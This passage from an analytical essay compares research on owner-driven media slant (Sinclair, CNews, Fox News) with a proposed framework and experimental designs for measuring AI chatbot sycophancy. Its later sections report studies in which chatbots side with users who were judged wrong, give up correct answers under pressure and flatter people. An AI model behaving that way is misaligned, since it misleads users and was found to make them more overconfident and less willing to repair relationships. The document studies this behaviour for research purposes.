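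Setting aside the effects of time, the channel's decisions account for about 80% of the differences between outlets in which camps get airtime. A later version, *Political Bias in the Media* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2025), puts this at three-quarters. Differences between hosts account for less than 10%. Hosts matter more to whether a programme has political guests at all, because some specialise in politics and others never cover it. The channel's share of those differences is only about 40%.

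The channel's three-quarters share includes every decision made above the host, including decisions to give the audience what it wants. It therefore shouldn't be read as the owners' share and compared with the 4% that Gentzkow and Shapiro found for newspapers. A channel whose managers cared only about ratings, and made every host follow the market research, would also have a large channel effect. The model controls for who is watching or listening at each hour, but not for the particular public that each channel attracts. Data on the movers can therefore be used to separate the influence of managers from that of journalists, but not to tell whether the managers follow the owner or the audience.

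Comparing channels that share an owner gives more direct evidence about owners' influence. Cagé and colleagues found that these channels differ widely in how much politics they cover but tend to favour the same political camps. Geography explained much of this kind of resemblance among American newspapers, but it can't explain it here because the French outlets all broadcast nationwide. An owner who wanted only a large audience might also do better to aim each channel at a different camp, so that the channels didn't compete with each other. The sample includes few owners, though, so the pattern is only suggestive.

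### Vincent Bolloré's takeover

In 2015 the billionaire Vincent Bolloré took control of Vivendi, the parent company of the television channels Canal+, C8 and i-Télé, a 24-hour news channel that later became CNews. Cagé and colleagues compared the three channels with the other outlets in their data. From September 2017 the radical right's share of political guests' time on the three channels was about five percentage points higher than expected from that comparison. This was a large increase, given that the radical right's share on the other outlets was 7.6%, and there was no sign of it before the takeover. The rise was greater on CNews alone. An earlier version of the study, *Hosting Media Bias* (Cagé, Hengel and colleagues, 2022), put the rise on CNews at nearly 15 points by 2019–20.

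Some of the change came from hosts who stayed and invited different guests. On their programmes the radical right gained 3.2 points, about 60% of the increase on the channels as a whole. Many other hosts left. On comparable channels, about half of hosts were still there a year later, and the takeover lowered that share by 15 points, with the largest drops among journalists and news presenters. Using salary records, Cagé and colleagues found that the compliance of those who stayed cost the new owner almost nothing, so an owner can change an outlet's politics without paying its staff much more.

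CNews and Canal+ initially lost viewers after the takeover, and Canal+ never recovered them. Cagé and colleagues conclude that the shift probably reflected Bolloré's preferences rather than the viewers'.

CNews's later success makes this less certain. In *Bolloré's CNews gives far-right a bullhorn as French presidential election looms*, a Reuters report, Rose and Stargardter (2026) write that the channel had 1% of the audience when it took its present name in 2017. By 2025 it was profitable and France's most-watched news channel, having replaced field reporting with cheaper panel discussions. Its supporters say it met a demand other channels ignored. Bolloré told a parliamentary inquiry that he did not interfere in its output, although he occasionally "flagged" topics and recommended people.

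These events fit either a political project or a commercial gamble. Whatever Bolloré's motives were, CNews may have gained by moving away from its competitors, like the rival papers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. The early loss of viewers shows that he wasn't catering to the audience he had bought, but he may have been looking for a different one. An owner who cared only about money might have lost patience when the first audience left, so the channel's later success doesn't prove that any owner would have done the same.

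### How far Fox News was from its largest audience

Cable news offers no comparable sale to study. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) instead estimates which slant would have attracted the most viewers and compares it with the slant each channel chose. This required separating conservatives' preference for watching Fox News from any effect the channel has in making its viewers more conservative.

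The instrument was the channel's number on the local cable menu. People watch a channel more when it is number 25 than number 65. The numbers were largely accidental, because cable companies in the 1990s often gave new channels the next free slot. Moving Fox News one standard deviation closer to the start of the menu added about 2.5 minutes of viewing a week. Among the people who watched more for this reason, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.3 percentage points.

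This method works only if cable companies didn't give Fox News better channel numbers in conservative places. Martin and Yurukoglu found that its channel number did not predict how an area had voted or donated in 1996, before Fox News could have had much effect. They also found that satellite subscribers, who get the same channel numbers nationwide, did not watch Fox News more in areas where its cable number was better. This is persuasive because satellite subscribers should share their neighbours' tastes.

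Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people choose channels close to their own views, and their views gradually move towards what they watch. They estimated how much viewers care about slant from changes in the channels' language over time, including MSNBC's move to the left, which began around 2006 as a change of business strategy. In the model, Fox News would have had the most viewers near the political centre, where it would have gained about five minutes of viewing a week in 2000 and 35 in 2008, on a base of about 60. Its actual slant was close to the one that would win the most votes for Republicans, and by 2008 it was slightly further right than that. CNN was far from the position that would have helped Democrats most.

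Fox News seems to have given up viewers for influence, but Martin and Yurukoglu warn against concluding that it gave up profit. In 2015 the channel earned 64% of its revenue from fees that cable companies pay to carry it, and they may pay more for a channel unlike the others. Advertisers also value some viewers more than others. The calculation holds rival channels fixed, but CNN might have responded to a more centrist Fox News. There are also too few cable news owners to repeat the test that Gentzkow and Shapiro ran on newspaper chains.

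The effect on votes also matters for the demand side, because if a channel makes its viewers more conservative, it has created some of their later demand for conservative news. An audience's tastes several years after a takeover are therefore weak evidence of what people wanted before it.

### Why owners can matter and still explain little

The newspaper result and the takeovers are compatible, because a share of variance depends on how many outlets an owner has as well as on how far the owner moves them. Sinclair illustrates this. On Martin and McCrain's scale its stations were on average 0.012 to the right of the others, and the standard deviation across stations was 0.02. Sinclair owned roughly one in eight of the stations in the later study. With those figures, the gap between Sinclair and everyone else accounts for

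0.12 × 0.88 × (0.012 / 0.02)² ≈ 0.04

or about 4% of the variance in slant. This is a rough calculation, and it is a coincidence that it gives the same number as the owners' share in the newspaper study. But it means that a researcher could find that Sinclair's ownership explains almost nothing about local television as a whole, even though the stations it bought in 2017 moved a full standard deviation to the right.

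Most newspaper owners in 2005 may have been more like Gray, which bought dozens of stations without clearly changing how local their news was. Researchers also tend to study the takeovers that people complain about. Sinclair and Bolloré were well known for their politics before anyone measured their effect, so their cases probably overstate how much an ordinary change of owner affects the news. The two bodies of research also cover different media and years, and a newspaper reader in 2005 may have been harder to keep than someone who leaves the local news on after dinner.

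The studies of sales are good at separating a new owner's decisions from the tastes of the existing audience, but much worse at showing whether the owner acted out of conviction, to cut costs or to attract a different audience. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need to know what the outlet would have earned with its old content. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated something close to that for newspapers, but there is no such estimate for Sinclair or CNews.

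Audiences' weak response to slant helps explain both results. Newspaper readers tolerate small departures from their ideal slant, and local television viewers seem even more tolerant. An owner with no political aims still has no reason to depart from what the audience prefers, but one with such aims can pursue them without losing much of the audience. The same might be true for the owner of a chatbot that people use mostly for things other than politics. Cable news channels sell mostly politics, and their viewers seem to care much more about slant. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that Fox News in 2008 was missing out on more than a third of the viewing it could have had.

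## Applying the newspaper model to chatbots

A newspaper prints one version of the news for everyone in its town, but a chatbot can give each user a different answer, so it can agree with two people who disagree. The newspaper equations have to change to allow for this. The version below is a new proposal rather than an established model.

Suppose users ask a chatbot how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that raising the minimum wage in their city would cost jobs. Its answer can be written as

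a = t + s(b − t) + μ

Here a is the answer, t is what the evidence supports, and b is what the user already believes. The provider's sycophancy, s, is how far the answer moves from the evidence toward the user's belief, as a fraction of the distance between them. The provider's own slant, μ, moves everyone's answer by the same amount in the same direction. If s and μ are both zero, the chatbot reports the evidence. If s is 1 and μ is zero, it repeats the user's belief.

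The s term has the same form as a monopoly newspaper's slant in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. The μ term resembles the owner effect in Gentzkow and Shapiro's supply equation, but it also includes unintentional errors. A chatbot trained on poor sources might give everyone an answer of 57 when the evidence supports 50, even if no one at the company has an opinion about the minimum wage.

### Two users and two providers

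Say the evidence supports 50. One user believes 20 and another believes 80, and both put the question to two providers.

| | User who believes 20 | User who believes 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 38 | 62 |
| Provider B | 48 | 66 |

Dividing the gap between a provider's two answers by the gap between the two beliefs gives s. Provider A's answers are 24 points apart and the beliefs are 60 apart, so its s is 0.4. Provider B's answers are 18 apart, so its s is 0.3. The two beliefs average 50, the same as the evidence, so a provider's slant is its average answer minus 50. Provider A's answers average 50, so it has no slant. Provider B's average 57, so it has a slant of 7.

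A test with only one of these users would be misleading. To the user who believes 80, B looks more sycophantic than A, because 66 is closer to 80 than 62 is, but B adds 7 points to its answer whatever the user believes. To the user who believes 20, B looks almost perfectly honest. Averaging all of a provider's answers, as the newspaper index does with a year of coverage, can also mislead. If most of A's customers believed 80, its average answer would be near 62, and A would seem to have an opinion of its own. Conlon and Schwardmann avoided both problems when they compared commercial models. They sent each model the same 60 opening messages, two for each of 30 decisions, with the user leaning a different way in each.

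Calculating s doesn't require knowing what the evidence supports, but calculating μ does. If the evidence supports 60, the same four answers imply that B has no slant and A has a slant of −6. So people who disagree about the minimum wage will also disagree about which company is biased, though they should be able to agree about which is more sycophantic.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation covers only the content of an answer, not flattery. In *AI Sycophancy*, LaMontagne describes an MIT project that calls sycophancy in content "numerical" and flattery "verbal".

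The equation also simplifies by treating s as a single number. Cheng and Reshidi cite evidence that models adopt a user's wrong answer more readily in international law than in elementary mathematics. In a numerical example from their theory, the company does best by shading answers fairly close to the user's belief and exaggerating those far from it, so s is positive for some answers and negative for others. Researchers would have to estimate s separately for each subject and check whether it changes with the size of the disagreement.

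A harder problem is that a user's belief can itself be evidence. If someone who runs a restaurant thinks a higher minimum wage will cost jobs, a sensible adviser might give that some weight. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by asking a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed third party's opinion, and with the same opinion stated as the user's own. Suppose the model answers 50% with no opinion, 56% when the third party believes 80%, and 62% when the user does. The first six-point rise could be a reasonable response to learning that somebody holds this view, while the second depends on that person being the user. If 56% is what the evidence now supports, s is 6/24, or 0.25, instead of 0.4.

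This correction may be too large because, as Atwell and colleagues acknowledge, mentioning only one side's opinion may hint at what the user thinks. Some of the first six points could therefore be sycophancy too. The correction may be too small when the user knows something a stranger wouldn't, such as their own symptoms.

### Readers, owners and reporters

Chatbot users correspond to newspaper readers, and AI companies to owners. Raters, the people whose choices between answers make up the preference data, are the closest equivalent to reporters. AI models that grade answers play a similar role.

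Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that if reporters always shared their readers' views, a newspaper that followed its reporters would look the same as one that followed its readers. Likewise, if raters and users like agreement equally, training on raters' choices produces the same chatbot as training on what users want, and nobody can tell from the chatbot which group the company was trying to please.

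A rater usually judges an answer without knowing whether it is right, while a user may find out later. Someone who is wrong about a tax rule may prefer an answer that agrees with them until the tax office corrects them. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment that uses this difference. They planned for 800 Americans to answer multiple-choice questions and rate an AI's answers to 30 of them. Half would learn the correct answer before rating and half afterwards. The experiment also randomises whether the AI is right separately from whether it agrees with the participant, to distinguish a taste for accuracy from a taste for agreement. Ratings given after learning the correct answer are closer to what users want on reflection, while the others are closer to what companies collect. If the two differ, a company that trains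 on ordinary ratings will miss its customers' considered preferences even if it is trying to follow them.

The comparison between raters and reporters is weaker in one respect, because a publisher who dislikes the reporters' politics has to hire new ones, while a chatbot company can rewrite the raters' instructions or give their choices less weight. Raters can therefore explain how a model became sycophantic, but they don't explain well why it stayed that way after the company noticed.

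### Why the newspaper regression doesn't carry over

Much of the newspaper evidence came from regressing each paper's slant on its readers' politics. Regressing many chatbot answers on users' beliefs in the same way wouldn't show that users wanted sycophancy. The slope, s, would probably be positive, but sycophancy is defined as answers tracking users' beliefs, so a positive slope would only show that it exists.

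A newspaper does not automatically share its town's views, so the match between them needed explaining. Gentzkow and Shapiro used separate circulation figures to show that readers bought more of what they agreed with. A chatbot may agree with its users for reasons unrelated to sales. Its training data includes a great deal of text in which people go along with each other, and the user's opinion is in the prompt. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found sycophancy even in models that had not yet had any preference training.

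A million conversations with Provider A would let us estimate very precisely that s is 0.4, but they would still provide only one observation of a company arriving at that value. The regression also measures demand by the user's belief, which is the wrong variable. In the newspaper study, "ideal" meant the slant that would sell best, and a user who believes 80 may want to hear 80, 65, or the truth.

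What needs explaining is s itself. Let s\* be the profit-maximising level. Then

s = s\* + d + e

where d is a deliberate departure from that level and e is a by-product of training that nobody chose. Provider A's 0.4 could be exactly what earns the most money. Or the best level could be 0.2, with careless training adding another 0.2. Or it could be 0.6, with the company holding back on principle. All three produce the same answers to the same users.

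An estimate of s\* would narrow down the explanations, though not completely. Profit can favour agreement even if nobody enjoys it, as in Cheng and Reshidi's theory, so a high s\* does not prove that users like agreement. The gap between s and s\* is also the sum of d and e. The company's response after it discovers the gap can help separate them. A firm that cares about profit should correct an accident that costs it money, while a deliberate departure should persist. The direction of the gap also helps. A company might well hold s below s\* because it thinks flattery is wrong. It is harder to see why one would knowingly lose money by agreeing with everybody, so an s above s\* is more likely to be an accident.

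This suggests a better version of the newspaper regression, with s on the left and s\* on the right, and subjects or groups of users in place of towns. If the most profitable level of sycophancy is 0.5 for relationship advice and 0.1 for tax, a company driven by demand should be more sycophantic about relationships by about 0.4. But careless training might produce the same pattern, because raters can check an answer about tax more easily than one about a marriage.

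### Randomised levels of agreement

The most direct way to estimate s\* is to assign people at random to chatbots with different values of s and record which ones they return to and pay for. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other ways. Researchers can then ask commercial chatbots the same questions to place them on the scale. If repeat use peaks at s = 0.2 and Provider A's chatbot has s = 0.4, A is supplying more agreement than its customers want.

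Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment compared two levels of agreement, which is enough to show whether people preferred more or less of it, but finding the level they liked best would take at least three. After each chat, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot again. They had a reason to answer honestly, because one of these choices took effect for a random 1% of them.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) offers a good template for a longer experiment. The researchers studied how much a chatbot tries to befriend its user, which is a different trait from agreement. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to this behaviour, and added or subtracted different amounts of it to make five versions, from cold to very warm. About 2,000 British adults then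 each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A second group had a single conversation and came back a month later. Someone could do the same with agreement, if they checked that the less and more agreeable versions were equally knowledgeable.

The main weakness of this design is that it measures use rather than profit. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee and chats twice as much costs the company more to serve and brings in no extra revenue, unless the habit stops them from cancelling. People paid to chat may also behave differently from people with a real decision to make. The ideal data would cover several levels of s over months of ordinary use and record who paid and who left. Companies can collect this, but outside researchers mostly have to build their own chatbot and recruit people to use it.

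### Model updates

An update that changes s for millions of people at once resembles the sale of a television station, so researchers can use difference-in-differences again. They would compare the change in use among people who got the update with the change among similar people who did not, assuming the two changes would have been the same without the update.

A good comparison group is hard to find. Developers' own consumer products usually switch everyone to the new model on release, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes, while businesses that have built the old model into their systems switch more slowly. They could serve as the comparison group, but their use follows working hours and contracts. A gradual release to randomly chosen users would be much better, and companies that release updates this way have the data.

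The biggest problem is that updates rarely change only sycophancy. A new model may also be faster, smarter and in the news. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o is unusually useful because it changed sycophancy so much, but it lasted only a few days, and much of the reaction came after people had read about it.

Researchers also can't tell from a model's name when it has changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of ChatGPT‑5 in early October 2025 with results from the same benchmark in mid-August. ChatGPT‑5's balance between good and bad behaviour had reversed, but results for the older ChatGPT‑4o had stayed about the same, which suggests that the test itself had not changed much. A study of updates therefore needs to take its own dated measurements of s repeatedly before and after each release.

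If a company withdraws an update that raised both s and profit, that is evidence of restraint or of fear for its reputation. Protecting its reputation may be a way to seek profit over a longer period.

### Consumer and business products from one company

Newspaper chains helped separate supply from demand because one owner served many audiences. An AI company may likewise sell similar models to the public and to businesses, who plausibly want different things. Consumers choose the product they will use themselves, and they may enjoy being agreed with. A firm buying an assistant for its accounts department is choosing for its employees and will bear the cost of the mistakes. If demand sets s, the consumer product should be more sycophantic, but if s is a by-product of training that both products share, they should be about equally sycophantic.

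*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) has the closest existing data. It compares models' responses in the consumer interface with their responses through the API, which software developers use. ChatGPT‑5.3 showed "moral sycophancy" in about 45% of cases in the consumer interface and 20% through the API, but it validated users' feelings at the same rate in both.

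The API is not quite a business product, though, because it supplies a model to which developers add their own instructions, whereas the consumer interface comes with the company's instructions. So the gap could reflect a decision about what consumers like, or a side effect of instructions written for another purpose. The design assumes that the products differ in s only because their customers differ. To check this, researchers would need the hidden instructions and settings for both products, both products' answers to the same questions on the same day, and separate estimates of how much agreement each group of customers wants.

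This also matters for research that isn't about business customers. Wang and Baumann (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, audited ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on tests that included sycophancy and found systematic differences between API and chatbot results. Most comparisons between companies use APIs because they are cheap and easy to automate, so these comparisons may not measure the product that ordinary users see.

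### Several companies with the same users

Two companies that compete for the same people face the same taste for agreement. What users want on average then can't explain both Provider A's 0.4 and Provider B's 0.3, so some of the difference must come from the companies' own decisions or accidents. Comparing competing companies is also the best way to find owner effects. Researchers can put the same political questions to every company's chatbot, posing as users from both sides, and check whether a company's μ stays similar from one model to the next.

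Many people do seem to use more than one assistant. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, 82.4% of the 170 active users who gave complete data used two or more. These users were tech-savvy, so the figure for the general public is probably lower. But people may use different assistants for different things, such as comfort and help with code, and want a different s from each. Companies may also choose different levels of s on purpose, as competing newspapers do in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. A difference between companies therefore does not prove that one of them has departed from its most profitable level. Researchers would need to know what each person uses each assistant for, and whether people switch when s changes.

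There are also very few companies. Du (2026) reports in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that a standard index of concentration in the market for running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. The index adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares, so 2,086 is roughly what five equal firms would produce. It doesn't measure the consumer chatbot market, but it gives a rough idea of how many companies there are to compare. With six companies, a correlation between s and some feature of the company has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 429 independent newspapers, about 0.1 would be enough. Testing more models from each company doesn't solve the problem, because a company's models share staff, data and methods.

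Similarity between companies is no easier to interpret. If every chatbot had an s of about 0.3, that might be because they all serve the same customers. But the companies also train their models in similar ways on similar kinds of text, so the shared s could be a by-product of training. Comparing newspapers won't reveal a push shared by every owner. Comparing chatbots likewise won't reveal a fault they all share, so finding one requires changing the training.

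### The same base model with different training

A base model is a program that has been trained to predict text but not yet taught to be an assistant. If two chatbots are built from the same base model, any difference in s must come from what happened afterwards. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares two of Meta's Llama models that share a base but had different later training. The newer one was about a tenth as sycophantic. Meta could evidently change s a great deal without training a new base model, but outsiders can't tell which part of the new training changed it, or whether Meta had sycophancy in mind.

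Yang and colleagues studied three families of models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training, which let them look more closely. They tested each copy for three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning correct answers when the user objects, echoing the user's political and philosophical opinions, and protecting the user's self-image when giving advice. They concluded that most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began, and suggested that developers' choice of training data may matter more than human preferences.

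A series of copies shows when sycophancy appears, but not what would have happened if the developers had left a stage out. Without an earlier stage, a later one might have produced the same amount of sycophancy by itself. Test results are also harder to compare at the beginning of the series, because a base model hasn't yet been trained to hold a conversation. For the advice test, Yang and colleagues had to give the base model differently worded prompts and ignore its incoherent replies.

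Users' tastes can also influence a model before preference training. If developers train a new model on example answers written by an older chatbot that was shaped by users' ratings, the new model inherits some of those users' preferences without anyone having rated it. So sycophancy that appears early may still reflect demand.

A cleaner experiment would train the same base model several times and change one part of the training each time. One version might learn from ordinary ratings, another from ratings that people gave after learning the correct answer, and a third from no ratings at all. The differences in s would show the effect of each change, at least for that model. The main assumption is that the result would hold for much larger commercial models, whose data and training methods are mostly secret. Even a perfect experiment would explain only how sycophancy enters the model. If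 a company knows which part of the training is responsible and keeps using it, finding out whether it does so for profit would again require studying its customers.

### When use changes what users want

All of these designs become harder to interpret if using a chatbot changes people's tastes. Suppose new users prefer an s of 0.2, but after a year with Provider A, whose s is 0.4, they prefer 0.35. A researcher who surveys them then will find that A's s is close to what they want. By the counterfactual test, demand is keeping s high at that point, but A created much of that demand.

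Some evidence suggests that tastes do change. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) warns of a loop in which sycophancy increases trust, people use the chatbot more, and their positive feedback makes later models more sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests another route, since people who enjoy human company less may turn to the chatbot more.

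However, tastes don't all move in the same direction. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, people at first rated the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, they became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the friendlier versions, though most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose access. If people respond to agreement the same way, first impressions would exaggerate how much they like it, and repeat use after several months would partly reflect attachment.

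A longer experiment could separate the tastes people start with from those they acquire. Researchers would recruit people who have hardly used chatbots, measure how much agreement they prefer, and randomly assign them a chatbot with high or low s for several months. Everyone would then choose freely between the two chatbots. If people who had used the more agreeable one chose it more often than the others did, the difference would be demand that the product created. Researchers would also have to track dropouts, because the people who disliked their chatbot most would be the most likely to leave before the final choice.

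## Experiments on whether users want agreement

In an international survey by Coelho and Hale, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites that survey and then reports an experiment in which the most accurate of four chatbots got the lowest ratings. Other experiments in which people tried more and less agreeable chatbots seem to contradict each other. In some, people clearly preferred the more agreeable chatbot, but in the largest one on everyday decisions, they slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

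### Agreement compared with criticism

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They first compared advice from 11 models with advice from people. On open-ended requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48% higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points. The comparison leaves out answers that took no clear side, and the typical model took a side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

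Chatbots could be more agreeable than people whether or not users like being agreed with. The evidence about demand comes from three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled one of their own real conflicts and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that took one of these two approaches.

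In all three experiments, people who got agreement rated the replies 9% to 15% higher. In the live chats, they also trusted the chatbot more. They rated their likelihood of returning with a similar question 0.61 points higher on a seven-point scale, an increase of 13%. One experiment separately varied whether the replies were warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone had little effect on the ratings, so people seem to have liked the agreement itself and not just a friendly manner.

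The size of this preference depends on what the agreeable chatbot was compared with. In the live chats, it endorsed users about as often as commercial products do, while the other chatbot disapproved of them. The researchers had instructed the other chatbot to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. They did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

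The criticism in the imagined disputes was deserved, at least according to the forum's verdict, but nobody knew who had been right in the conflicts discussed in the live chats. Myra Cheng and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts. A chatbot that finds fault with every user in such conflicts also goes beyond the evidence, but in the opposite direction, so its s in the equation for a chatbot's answer would be negative. Someone could prefer the agreeable chatbot to that one without wanting undeserved agreement.

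Experiments on political conversations had a similar result and a similar limitation. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, who preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose them when they could. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), the third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the user's side, while others only validated or disagreed. People's enjoyment depended mainly on the validation.

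*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Ibrahim and colleagues, includes the missing neutral chatbot. In one of its experiments, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with each of three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. All three had the same instructions about tone. To make the neutral one, the researchers had a second model remove the validating language from the first model's answers. When participants chose the chatbot they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance.

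This is good evidence that many people want some validation when they talk about their own lives. They did not seem to mistake validation for good advice. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective.

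The preference also lasted through a three-week study by the same team. People who used the sycophantic chatbot kept finding their conversations more helpful than people who used the neutral or challenging ones did, and they felt increasingly understood. The researchers chose topics in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so agreement was often unwarranted. But the neutral chatbot was less validating than an ordinary one, so the result doesn't show whether people want more sycophancy than they already get.

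### More agreement than chatbots already give

Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,510 Americans and 30 tasks that economists often study. Each person did ten of the tasks, which included dividing money with a stranger, forecasting the stock market, working out a tax bill and saying how far they supported a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided at once, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to a more sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot had the same instructions as the ordinary one, plus one to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

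The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 61.9% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. The extra instruction increased that share to 77.3%, higher than in any of the 102 commercial models the researchers also tested.

On five-point scales, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, compared with about 65% who wanted it overall. This last difference could be due to chance, but its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 0.1, so any preference for more agreement on these tasks is probably very small.

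The measures could detect differences that people cared about. Half the conversations used GPT‑5.2 and half used the older GPT‑4o. People rated the newer model 0.18 points higher on usefulness and 0.12 points higher on enjoyment, and were 5.6 points more likely to want to use it again. A large increase in sycophancy therefore affected these ratings much less than a better model did.

It is less clear that people disliked the agreement itself. The more sycophantic chatbot also gave fewer facts and, on tasks with a correct answer, was right less often. Both would make it less useful even to someone who didn't mind being agreed with. The fall in enjoyment is harder to explain this way, but it was only half as large.

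Naveed and Fain tested versions of GPT‑5.4‑mini that were less and more sycophantic than the ordinary model. They instructed the "objective" version to put accuracy first and to change its position only if the user gave a good reason. They instructed two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and gave the ordinary version no special instructions. In the first of two studies, 200 people each used one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard.

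| Version | Accuracy after repeated objections | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The accuracy column comes from a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The other columns show how much higher participants rated each version on five-point scales. Ratings rise sharply from the objective version to the ordinary one, then stay about level, even though the most sycophantic version abandoned nearly all its correct answers in the accuracy test.

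Participants were discussing matters of opinion, so they never saw those answers. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily miss a difference of a quarter of a point, so it can't confirm or rule out the small fall that Conlon and Schwardmann found. The ordinary version was also already very flattering. In another test, when users said they really liked a piece of work, it gave more positive feedback about 95% of the time, slightly more often than the sycophantic versions did. Participants may also have rated the objective version lower because of how it disagreed, since the instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as its willingness to agree.

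Testing more levels of validation may reveal a peak. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, studied replies with five levels of validation to people who share a problem. As validation increased, trust in the AI and its perceived competence rose and then fell. People may still enjoy a reply that they don't quite trust, so the level they like best may differ from these peaks.

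### A middle level, or different tastes for different subjects

Myra Cheng and colleagues compared roughly today's level of agreement with criticism, and Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with something higher. Both results would follow if people like a level near today's best. The formula that Gentzkow and Shapiro used for newspaper readers can be adapted to show this:

value = ū − γ(s − ideal)²

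Here s is the chatbot's sycophancy instead of a newspaper's slant, and γ is again how much people mind a departure from their ideal. Suppose the ideal is 0.40 and today's chatbots are at 0.35. Moving to 0.50 raises the squared distance from 0.0025 to 0.01. Moving to zero raises it to 0.16, an increase 21 times as large. An experiment that removed all sycophancy would therefore show a strong preference for agreement, while one that added a little would show a weak preference against it.

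A small response near today's level of agreement could also mean that γ is close to zero, so people don't care how much a chatbot agrees with them and will accept almost any amount. The large differences between objective and ordinary chatbots suggest that people do care when agreement drops well below today's level, but they may still be indifferent to increases. Naveed and Fain's results look more like this kind of plateau than a peak.

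If users' preference for agreement peaks at some level, a company that accidentally makes its model too agreeable will lose some goodwill and has a reason to correct the mistake. If the preference plateaus instead, the company neither gains nor loses by adding agreement, so users' preferences would not stop the level from drifting upwards.

Users' tastes may also differ, with some wanting more agreement and others less, so that the average barely moves. When people chose among three chatbots, 45.4% picked the neutral or challenging one, which fits this explanation. A company that can adapt its chatbot to each person might then find that some users want more sycophancy even though the average user doesn't.

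Or whether users want agreement could depend on the subject. Someone who has just fallen out with a friend may want support, while someone working out a tax bill mostly wants the right number. Posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum suggest this difference. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes people who are irritated by praise before the answer to a technical question, and others, often isolated or coping with trauma, who go to the chatbot for affirmation. People who post about sycophancy are not typical users, but the contrast is plausible.

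Before each of the first nine tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about that task or a later one. Participants were more interested in help with tasks that were complex or had a correct answer, and less interested in help with tasks that involved a moral choice. The results therefore apply more to situations where people want information than to those where they want comfort.

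The topic alone is unlikely to explain all the results, because Yu and Rau tested replies to people with problems and found that too much validation still reduced trust. Naveed and Fain also found that people preferred ordinary chatbots to objective ones on policy questions, which are not personal disputes. A preference for a moderate level of sycophancy, higher for personal matters than for factual ones, would fit all of these results. To test this, researchers would have to try the same range of levels on several topics, including a less sycophantic chatbot for the economic tasks and one more sycophantic than today's for personal conflicts.

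### What agreement does to people's conduct and choices

People might not want agreement if they could see how it affected them. In Myra Cheng and colleagues' live chats, participants who talked to the agreeable chatbot felt 25% more "in the right" afterwards than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. Part of the reason may be that the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

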